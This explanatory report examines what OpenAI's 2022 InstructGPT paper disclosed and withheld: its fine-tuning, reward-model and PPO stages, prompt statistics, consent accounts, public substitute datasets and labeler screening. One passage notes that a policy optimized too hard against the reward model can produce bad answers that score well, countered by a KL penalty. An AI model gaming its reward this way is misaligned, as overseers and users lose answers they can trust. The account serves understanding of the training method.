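# What OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper disclosed and withheld about its training pipeline

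## What InstructGPT was and how it was trained

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by further training its GPT-3 models on examples and judgments from people, so that they would do what users asked. OpenAI later used nearly the same methods for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) and its appendices outline the full method and give most of the training settings. OpenAI did not release the trained models, or the customer prompts and contractor-written answers used to train them.

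### GPT-3 and the API

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a stretch of text. It trained eight sizes of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each on 300 billion tokens. Most of that text came from the web, and the rest came from books and Wikipedia. Researchers call this first stage of training pretraining.

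Users can give a model like this instructions only through the prompt, the text that the model continues. Brown and colleagues got GPT-3 to do useful tasks by putting solved examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100. For a translation, the user would type several English sentences, each followed by its French version, then one more English sentence, and the model would continue the pattern. This did not change the model's parameters.

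In June 2020 OpenAI released its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models: the income would pay for research, few others could afford to run models so large, and the company could cut off customers who misused them. So OpenAI had decided to keep its model weights (the parameter values) private well before InstructGPT. The API also gave it a steady supply of requests from real users, which few research groups had. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

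### Why GPT-3 did not reliably follow instructions

Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from carrying out a request, though the two often coincide because on the web an answer tends to follow a question. OpenAI's 2022 post announcing InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, includes an example where they differ. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 responded with four more assignments of the same sort, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since the prompt could easily appear in a list of classroom exercises, but it is useless as a reply. InstructGPT's output began "People went to the moon".

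Ouyang and colleagues give similar examples. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When asked what a list does in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options but did not answer the question. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, but did not hand-pick the outputs. They report that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so it had the ability, but users could not rely on it to answer. OpenAI suggested thinking of the later training as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had.

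### One prompt through the three stages

Suppose the moon-landing prompt had reached InstructGPT's training data. It could have passed through three stages.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers. A labeler reads a prompt, works out what the user probably wants, and writes a good answer, called a demonstration. For a prompt about the moon landing, this might be three short sentences about astronauts who flew to the moon in a rocket, walked around and came home. The researchers collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and continued GPT-3's training on them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on instructions followed by good answers instead of web pages. A model that predicts this kind of text well will tend to answer when given an instruction.

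In the second stage, a model produces four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. One answer might be accurate but use words no six-year-old knows, another might be simple but wrong about who went, and a third might digress into gravity. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs) and use the pairs to train a separate model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answer the labeler preferred tends to get the higher number.

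The reward model can now score answers in place of the labeler, which makes reinforcement learning practical. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. It answers the moon-landing prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the process repeats with another prompt. Nobody writes or ranks answers during this stage, so its prompts need no human labels.

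The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labelers' judgment. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models correctly predicted which of two answers a labeler would prefer about 72% of the time, even for labelers whose rankings they had been trained on. A policy optimized hard enough for the reward model's score can end up producing bad answers that score well. To counter this, the researchers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. (KL, or Kullback–Leibler, divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.) At each token, the training program compares the probabilities under the policy and the SFT model, and the penalty grows as the policy drifts away from the SFT model. If adding cheerful filler to the moon-landing answer raised its score, the penalty would grow as the text became less like what the SFT model would produce.

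The penalty does not correct for preferences that labelers put into the rankings. InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict it, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and that the reward model learned this preference.

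The researchers could repeat the ranking and reinforcement stages by collecting new rankings of the newest policy's outputs, although most of their comparisons came from SFT models. Unless otherwise noted, "InstructGPT" in the paper refers to a variant named PPO-ptx, in which the policy also continues to train on ordinary pretraining text.

Little of this outline was new in 2022. In OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices, then used PPO with a KL penalty to optimize the summarization model against it. Ouyang and colleagues say they follow that work, but they applied it to a far wider range of requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. An informed reader could therefore have guessed the general method before the paper appeared, but not the prompts, people and settings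 OpenAI used to make it work across so many kinds of request.

### From the first deployment to ChatGPT

OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021, before publishing the paper. It gave this date in a footnote to its announcement a year later. OpenAI trained these early models only on demonstrations, without the ranking and reinforcement stages. Customers who tried them on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, supplied most of the prompts for the models in the paper.

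On 27 January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT and made it the default on its API. The researchers posted the paper on arXiv on 4 March. A revised version went to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, held from 28 November to 9 December 2022. Ouyang and colleagues shortened the main text and moved some of the training detail into the appendices, so people who read only the main text will get a different impression of how much the researchers disclosed depending on the version.

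OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, while the conference was on, according to a same-day notice from Weights & Biases, *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. It started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. People still go to the 2022 paper for detail, largely because the announcement covers all this in three short paragraphs and links back to InstructGPT.

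### The headline results

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They evaluated the models mainly by having labelers judge which model's output was better for the same prompt. These prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. When both models were 175B, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time (95% confidence interval). Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the best text they found added before every prompt, GPT-3 did better, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time.

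The comparison could have favored InstructGPT because the judges included the people whose preferences had shaped the model, and because customers had written the test prompts with an instruction-following model in mind. The researchers checked for both problems. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3. Neither check could remove the limitation that labelers had to guess what the users who wrote the prompts wanted.

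InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture, and Ouyang and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the models to fine-tuning on their human data. If that is right, the prompts, demonstrations and rankings are the part of the pipeline an outsider would most want disclosed.

### What counts as disclosure, and what counts as evidence

It helps to separate three degrees of disclosure, because a researcher can be open in one sense and closed in another.

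*Described* means that the authors explain something in words but leave the reader to guess at the details. Ouyang and colleagues write, for example, that they thinned out duplicate prompts by looking for ones that "share a long common prefix", but not how long the prefix had to be. *Specified* means that they give exact numbers or formulas, which others can use directly in their own programs. For example, they report training the SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. *Released* means that the public can get the thing itself and check what the authors wrote about it. OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, holds samples of the models' outputs on public benchmarks.

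Several kinds of evidence show how much OpenAI disclosed, and they are useful for different questions. The paper's text is conclusive evidence of what OpenAI described and specified. It is much weaker evidence of omissions, since a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI left a step out of the paper or never took it.

OpenAI's other statements can reveal some of those omissions. For instance, OpenAI mentioned in a footnote to the January announcement that it used a slightly different method to train the models on its API. But such statements tend to be brief, and OpenAI wrote many of them to introduce a product.

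When a capable team tries to reproduce the pipeline from the published account and gets stuck, the sticking point is a good clue to what the account omits. It isn't proof, because outsiders also lacked GPT-3's weights and OpenAI's labelers, and a poor result may come from a poorer starting point. A successful reproduction shows that a recipe works, but not that OpenAI used it.

People who did the work can describe practical knowledge that nobody wrote down, but their testimony depends on memory and on who relays it. Scale AI's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022) relays what Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, said about the models' remaining weaknesses. Scale AI was one of the two sources of OpenAI's labelers, so it had a stake in how the project looked.

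Outside researchers also rate several companies against the same list of questions, which lets readers compare OpenAI with its competitors in a way they can't from a single paper. The ratings depend heavily on the list, and a rater who asks only whether a company disclosed an item may give full marks for a sentence that no engineer could use.

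## What the paper disclosed about its prompts, and the prompts it kept back

OpenAI published detailed statistics about its training prompts but almost none of the prompts themselves. Readers can use the statistics to work out several things the researchers did not state, including roughly how many customers supplied the data.

### Who wrote the prompts

Ouyang and colleagues built a separate training set for each of the three stages. In an appendix, they count the prompts in each set by source. The totals and percentages below are calculated from those counts.

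| Training set | Labeler-written prompts | User prompts | Total | User share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 11% |
| Reward model (RM) | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 100% |

Labelers wrote about nine in ten of the prompts for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while customers supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. Customers did not often send instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly, so at first labelers had to write some before OpenAI could train a model that customers would want to instruct.

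Some of the labelers' prompts were arbitrary tasks, and the researchers asked only that they be varied. Others were based on uses people had described when applying for API access. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first read the applications and turned them into vague task descriptions. The rest were few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples and inflate the prompt count.

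For a few-shot prompt, a labeler wrote one instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", and several tweets with the right answers. From K tweets the researchers could make K training examples, each asking about one tweet and showing the other K − 1 with their answers. They also sampled different sets of solved examples for the same instruction, which they say is why labeler-written prompts so outnumber user prompts in the SFT set. They do not report a typical K or the number of distinct instructions, so readers cannot tell how many separate tasks the 11,295 prompts represent.

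The length statistics suggest that few-shot prompts make up a large part of the set. The median labeler-written prompt is 324 tokens long, compared with 67 for user prompts, but the median demonstration is shorter for labeler-written prompts, at 18 tokens compared with 39. A prompt containing a list of labeled tweets would typically be long and have a very short answer. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths gives about 620,000 tokens of demonstrations, including those held out for validation. That is about as much text as five novels, so the file was small enough to release.

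Ouyang and colleagues also report the average number of prompts per customer. It is 6.01 in the PPO training set, which implies about 5,200 customers, and 31.55 in the PPO validation set, which implies about 510. They do not explain why customers in the validation set contributed so many more prompts each.

### From rankings to comparisons

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so rankings of four to nine answers gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers did not publish how often labelers ranked four answers, how often five, and so on, which leaves a wide range for the total:

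- at least 33,207 × 6 = 199,242 pairs, if every ranking had four answers
- at most 33,207 × 36 = 1,195,452 pairs, if every ranking had nine

If labelers ranked each number of answers from four to nine equally often, the total would be about 642,000 pairs. The reward model trained on fewer than these calculations give, because the researchers dropped ties, which they had encouraged labelers to mark when two answers seemed about equally good.

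The number of pairs is also larger than the number of separate judgments. A labeler who ranks answer A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C, and eight comparisons between neighbors determine the full ranking of nine answers. The 33,207 prompts are therefore a better guide than the pairs to how much ranking work OpenAI paid for.

### What the prompts asked for

Labelers sorted the reward model's prompts into ten use cases. Ouyang and colleagues published each use case's share of the prompts and, separately, its prompt lengths.

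| Use case | Share of prompts | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 166 |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 |

Unlike "open" questions, "closed" questions come with a text or a list of options that contains the answer. Generation and brainstorming, which have no single right answer, make up 57% of the prompts. Classification and both kinds of question answering, where a program can often check the answer, make up about 18%.

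The published counts may slightly overstate how much data the models trained on. The researchers write in their training notes that they filtered out prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens. But their length tables include prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, and the tables' prompt counts match the dataset sizes exactly, so they apparently counted the prompts before removing the long ones. The filter could have removed a noticeable share of the SFT set, where a quarter of the prompts are longer than 632 tokens.

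Nearly all the prompts were in English. An automatic classifier labeled 96% of about 110,000 prompts as English, and the researchers think the true share may be 99% or more because the classifier makes mistakes. The rest were in at least 20 other languages.

Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, but only 0.9% of the SFT prompts. At that rate, the SFT set holds about 115 demonstrations of how to respond to a sensitive request. The figure is rough because the researchers changed the annotation categories during the project and labelers did not mark every prompt for every category, but it suggests that InstructGPT learned to handle such requests mainly from rankings rather than written demonstrations.

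### Four accounts of consent and filtering

In 2022, OpenAI gave differing accounts of how it collected and cleaned user prompts in four documents. The January announcement covers this in a footnote. OpenAI also wrote a model card, a short fact sheet about a model, which IC3 DevOps' *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022) reproduces. The fullest account is in the March preprint, parts of which the researchers rewrote for the conference version and its supplement.

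| Document | Source of user prompts | Notice to users | Limit on prompts | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Playground only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Human annotators remove it from all prompts |
| Model card | Playground | Recurring notification | Not mentioned | Filter on training prompts |
| Preprint | Playground only | Alert on switching to an InstructGPT model | 200 per user ID in the main text, roughly 200 per organization in the appendix | Filter on training prompts |
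| Conference version | API | Alert on every use of the API | Roughly 200 per organization | Filter on training prompts |

The Playground runs on the API, so the conference version is correct about the source but less specific. Its account of consent is hard to take literally, though, because an alert can pop up on a web page but not in a company's software that sends requests to the API automatically. The preprint's account makes more sense. In it, Ouyang and colleagues explain that they used only Playground prompts because informed consent was easier to get there, and that they took nothing from customers' finished products. Someone who read only the conference version could think that InstructGPT learned from the live traffic of hundreds of applications, when it learned from people trying things out on a web page.

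The consent also came from the person who entered the prompt. The researchers' illustrative prompts have slots for an email and a customer service chat transcript. A developer who pasted in real ones could agree to OpenAI's terms, but the people who wrote the email or took part in the chat had no say.

Whether the limit of 200 prompts applied to each user or each organization could affect the results. If it applied to each user, ten employees of one company could have contributed 2,000 prompts, giving that company's particular needs more weight in training. The researchers also used these IDs to separate training prompts from test prompts. In the preprint's main text, they write that they split the data by user ID, which could put two colleagues working on the same product on opposite sides of the split and make the test easier than it looks. In both appendices, they write that they split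 by organization so that the validation set would contain different use cases. They probably did split by organization, since they give a reason for it, but the preprint's main text has never matched the appendices.

The preprint and the supplement also describe different ways of removing duplicates. The preprint describes looking for prompts that share a long opening, while the supplement describes looking for prompts contained entirely within another prompt. If a customer sent the same long instructions 50 times, each time with a different article pasted at the end, the preprint's method would catch these prompts as near-duplicates, but the supplement's would keep all 50. The researchers may have used both methods at different times.

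OpenAI wrote in the announcement's footnote that its annotators removed personal information from the prompts, which suggests editing. In the appendix to both versions of the paper, the researchers write that they filtered out prompts containing personal information, which suggests discarding them. OpenAI does not report in any of the four accounts how many prompts this affected or how much personal information the process missed.

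### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI did not release the real user prompts, the rankings, or the demonstrations apart from a few printed samples. In their place, the researchers wrote roughly three dozen prompts they call "fictional but realistic", such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The preprint has about two dozen more in the style of prompts for the ordinary GPT-3. These examples give a good sense of the range of requests, but readers can't use them to check the published statistics or find out how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

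In their account of the data, Ouyang and colleagues do not say why they withheld the prompts. They say they filtered out personal information to stop the models from learning sensitive details about customers, but readers can only infer that this concern also kept them from publishing the prompts. The usual explanations (privacy, OpenAI's agreements with customers, and commercial value) all come from other people or from inference.

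Privacy is the best supported of these. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined about 12,000 real instructions from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The site's operators had tried to remove every conversation with personal information before releasing the data. Yu and colleagues still found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text, which a language model flagged and people verified. Releasing OpenAI's prompts after a similar cleaning would probably have exposed some customers' personal information.

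Yu and colleagues, however, do not think that keeping prompts secret removes the privacy risk. They point out that annotators must read personal information to remove it, and that a model can memorize training text and later repeat it to strangers. By their argument, customers faced some risk as soon as OpenAI collected their prompts, whether or not it published them.

Customer agreements may explain why OpenAI withheld the prompts. Users saw a notice that OpenAI could use their prompts to train future models, but agreeing to that is different from agreeing to let anyone download them. OpenAI could also have asked for permission to publish the prompts, but it would presumably have collected fewer.

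Neither explanation fits the SFT set well. Paid labelers wrote 89% of its prompts, and OpenAI had already anonymized the applications that inspired some of them, so it could have released these prompts and their demonstrations with little risk to customers. Commercial value is a plausible reason for holding them back, since the researchers credit their human data with the whole difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3. It is also possible that nobody at OpenAI thought the release was worth the work, and no public evidence shows which reason is correct.

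### Whether public data would have done as well

Withholding the data would matter less if public data worked equally well. Ouyang and colleagues tested two public collections, FLAN and T0, which other researchers had made by adding written instructions to existing datasets for tasks such as question answering and classification. They fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. To give the public data a fair chance, they tried more than one learning rate and kept the version of each model that scored best with their own reward model. For both collections, that version had trained on 896,000 examples. With FLAN, the score had stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

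The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 on customers' prompts, and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen opening text. Both did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on about one-seventieth as many examples. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's output to the SFT model's 29.8 ± 2% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8 ± 2% of the time. The researchers call this "slightly worse", which seems an understatement, since both models lost about seven comparisons in ten. InstructGPT beat the same SFT model 73.4 ± 2% of the time. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time.

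The researchers offer two explanations. The public datasets concentrate on tasks that a program can grade, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. The makers of such datasets also have difficulty matching the variety of real users' requests.

Both explanations are about the prompts, but the models differed in much more than that. The SFT model learned from answers written by OpenAI's labelers, while the FLAN and T0 answers came from the original datasets and were often just a word or a label. The SFT model also trained on its data 16 times, while the FLAN and T0 models trained on each example only once. The group of labelers who wrote demonstrations for OpenAI also judged the results, on prompts from the same source as much of OpenAI's training data. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the prompts by having their labelers write answers to the FLAN and T0 prompts,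 then training on those answers.

The test is even weaker evidence about customers' prompts in particular, because they made up just 11% of the SFT set. The set that beat the public datasets consisted mostly of tasks that labelers had invented. This suggests that a team without customers could do well by paying people to write varied tasks and good answers.

An outside experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of test. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3, using OpenAI's paid service. They trained one version on 50,000 examples of T0's data and another on about 52,000 instructions that GPT-3 had generated, starting from 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote. They compared these with an early InstructGPT model from the API on 119 conventional language tasks, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording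 matched a reference answer. Plain GPT-3 scored 6.8, the T0 version 37.9, the self-generated version 39.9 and InstructGPT 40.8.

So OpenAI's private data gave hardly any advantage on tasks like those in the public datasets. Wang and colleagues then wrote new instructions closer to what users might ask, and had people rate the answers. The models trained on public datasets did much worse on these instructions. The model trained on self-generated examples came within five percentage points of the early InstructGPT, even though only 54% of a sample of those examples were valid in every respect. This weakens the idea that OpenAI's prompts were irreplaceable, at least for supervised fine-tuning. The InstructGPT model in this comparison was not one of the paper's PPO-ptx models, so the experiment does not show whether synthetic prompts would also have been adequate for the later stages.

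### Public substitutes

Since 2023, several groups have released data that partly replaces what OpenAI withheld. The demonstrations were the easiest part to replace. In April 2023, the software company Databricks released more than 15,000 prompts and answers along with its model Dolly 2.0. About 5,000 of its employees helped write them. Willison pointed out in *Free Dolly* that, unlike the makers of other recent instruction-tuned models, Databricks did not use training data from GPT-3. The license allows commercial use.

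Databricks took its task categories from the InstructGPT paper. In its description of the data, which DagsHub hosts a copy of, Databricks refers to the paper's "seven" categories and adds a free-form one. Ouyang and colleagues list ten, and Databricks left out chat and rewriting, which together account for 15% of OpenAI's prompts. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, followed the paper more closely in No Robots (2023), a set of 10,000 prompts with human-written answers. It matched the paper's percentages almost exactly, with 4,560 generation tasks and 1,240 open questions. The paper's table of use cases was therefore specific enough for others to build on without the prompts behind it.

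People who write prompts on request are guessing at what users would ask. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, acknowledged this kind of bias in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), noting that the writers worked for a tech company, most were men, and few were doctors or musicians. OpenAI's labeler-written prompts must have had a similar problem, but most of its reward model prompts and all of its PPO prompts came from users.

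The closest substitutes for the prompts from OpenAI's users are collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023. Yu and colleagues filtered it to about 200,000 instructions by removing duplicates and non-English prompts, among other steps, which left more than six times as many as in OpenAI's PPO set. For WildChat (2024), researchers gathered about a million conversations by giving free access to ChatGPT to people who let them collect and publish their conversations. In its notice, OpenAI did not ask users for permission to publish their prompts.

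These collections are larger than OpenAI's, but their prompts come from different kinds of people. OpenAI's came from developers and others who had joined a waitlist for the API in 2020 and 2021, many of whom were probably testing ideas for products. The newer prompts come from members of the public who wanted to use a free chatbot or compare several. The collections can replace OpenAI's PPO prompts, which needed no human labels, but not its human-written demonstrations, because the answers in the collections come from models.

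Public rankings took longer to become plentiful. Volunteers for the OpenAssistant project wrote and rated conversations, and the project released the results in 2023 so that alignment research would depend less on a few laboratories. In 2024, Wang, Dong and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA released HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that companies may use commercially to train reward models. They noted that providers of models like GPT-4 restrict commercial use of preference data that others generate with those models, which makes human judgments more valuable. NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, with more than 40,000 human-annotated comparisons covering programming and several languages. Datasets like these are probably better for training a reward model today than OpenAI's 2021 rankings would be, because their answers come from much stronger models.

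A company could also publish imitations of its users' prompts. Yu and colleagues trained a model on real prompts under differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single prompt can affect the result. They used the model to generate a million artificial prompts, sorted these into 1,000 groups, and kept about 310,000 so that the mix of groups matched the real data. In a small test of reinforcement learning with a 1.3B model, the artificial prompts worked about as well as the real ones. The privacy guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so it would be weaker for a customer who had sent OpenAI 200 prompts on the same subject.

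Usable public data now exists for every stage of training a model to follow instructions, but it hardly helps anyone check OpenAI's results. A researcher would still need OpenAI's own files to find out whether the training set contained near-copies of the test prompts, or whether InstructGPT's tendency to hedge came from the demonstrations.

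## What the paper disclosed about its labelers and their instructions

InstructGPT learned what a good answer was from its labelers, so the account of who they were and what OpenAI told them partly makes up for the missing training data. The researchers described how they hired and surveyed the labelers, and they included screenshots of the labeling software. But the instructions they released are for evaluating models and rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas the labelers who produced the training data were told to put helpfulness first.

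### How OpenAI chose its labelers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. According to Scale AI, OpenAI hired the freelancers itself and Scale AI recruited the other labelers. Neither company says how many labelers were in each group. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues thank the labelers by name, in a list of 40 entries that includes one name twice.

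Some customers' prompts touched on controversial subjects. The researchers therefore wanted people who could spot harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They screened candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. The researchers had labeled the same examples and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
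- Candidates ranked several model answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced response. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
- Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" The researchers wanted a team that could collectively cover many areas, but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

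The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The last question had no cutoff, and they say this question is why they ultimately chose the team subjectively, using anonymized results. They do not report how many people took the test, how many items it contained, or how often they hired someone below a cutoff. Another team could copy the test's design but would have to write its own questions and decide on the right answers.

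The screening test used the researchers' own judgment as the standard for flagging, ranking and writing, so it favored people who already judged answers much as the OpenAI team did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the models partly to their own preferences, which they attribute to writing the instructions and answering the labelers' questions. The screening test probably had a similar effect before the work began.

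### How often labelers agreed

The training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The researchers call this quite high for such a complex task and compare it with OpenAI's earlier summarization project, in which researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The researchers do not explain how they counted ties.

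The researchers also hired a separate group from the same two sources to help evaluate the models. These held-out labelers produced no training data and did not take the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did, 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues do not discuss the difference. The two groups may have judged different material, so the difference is weak evidence that screening was useless. Choosing between an InstructGPT answer and a rambling GPT-3 answer, for example, is easier than choosing between two answers from the same model.

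An average agreement rate also conceals how the disagreements were distributed, and this affects how good the reward model looks. Two simplified cases would both give the training labelers' rate of 72.6%:

- On every pair of answers, about 84% of labelers prefer the same one. A model that always picked the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen labeler 84% of the time.
- Labelers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. No model could then match a randomly chosen labeler more than about 73% of the time.

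If the test pairs were similar, the reward models' accuracy of 72.4 ± 0.4% on the labelers they were trained on could improve a lot in the first case but is almost as high as possible in the second. Readers would need several labelers' judgments of the same pairs to tell which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI itself had few such judgments, because it had only one labeler judge most comparisons to save money.

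The 72.4% figure comes from an experiment that tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular labelers. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four, and tested them on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once, using three random starting points. Accuracy on the left-out labelers was 69.6 ± 0.9%, about three percentage points lower than on the labelers whose rankings the models had seen.

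So the reward model learned preferences that most of the labelers shared. The experiment cannot show whether people outside the team share them, because all five groups had passed the same test and worked under the same researchers. The held-out labelers provide a slightly broader check, since OpenAI did not screen them, but they came from the same vendors and also received instructions from OpenAI.

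### What the surveys found

OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Nine in ten had a university degree, and about three-quarters were under 35. Men and women replied in nearly equal numbers.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. The published nationality percentages fit 18 survey responses: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries. Americans and Filipinos make up only 7 of the 18, so the description is accurate only if Bangladesh, usually considered part of South Asia, is counted as Southeast Asian. The survey's published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, which may explain the mistake.

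So few labelers replied that each one counts for more than five percentage points, and those who did not reply could easily change the results. The survey still shows that the labelers were a small, young and highly educated group, many of them living far from the customers whose intentions they were trying to guess. The researchers state that the group does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

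The same 19 people answered questions about the job. The researchers published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions made clear what to do | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
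| Overall, glad to have done the task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

These results are probably too favorable. Contractors who disliked the work had less reason to fill in a voluntary survey, and those who hoped for more work from OpenAI had a reason to be polite, even though the survey was anonymous.

### What labelers saw on the screen

The paper includes screenshots of the labeling interface, which the researchers used as well as the labelers. On the first screen, a labeler saw one answer at a time, rated its overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers list eleven of these:

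- whether the answer attempted the wrong task, broke or satisfied a constraint in the prompt (such as a length limit), or made up information
- whether it would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant
- whether it contained sexual content, contained violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice, or encouraged or failed to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm
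- whether it expressed an opinion or a moral judgment

After rating each answer separately, the labeler moved to a second screen and ranked the answers from best to worst. The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings and used the ratings and flags to help evaluate the models. The order of the screens may have improved the rankings, because labelers checked each answer for specific faults before comparing the answers. The researchers did not test this, and they write that the effect of interface design on labelers' data needs more study.

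Labelers at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers replaced this flag with narrower ones because it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. For example, labelers could not see whether a customer planned to put a violent passage in a novel or in a message to a stranger, where it might be dangerous. The narrower flags were easier to apply, but most of the problems they covered were too rare in customers' prompts to show a statistically significant difference between models.

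Labelers could skip a prompt if they could not tell what the user wanted, and the researchers generally told them to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked. For simple instructions in other languages, labelers sometimes used a translation service. Long Ouyang said none of the labelers were programmers, according to Scale AI, so InstructGPT presumably got little expert feedback on code. The researchers do not report how many prompts labelers skipped. If labelers skipped specialized requests most often, the training data would have contained fewer of them than customers sent.

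### The published instructions, and a trade-off worked through

The appendix excerpts at length the instructions for the final evaluations on customers' prompts, and links to the full document. Labelers were told to judge whether answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, uses clear language, and does not ramble. A truthful one does not invent details in a summary, and corrects a false premise in a question. A harmless one does not denigrate people, give bad real-world advice, or include sexual or violent content that nobody asked for.

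These aims can conflict. Under the instructions, labelers should then, for most tasks, prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one. They should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

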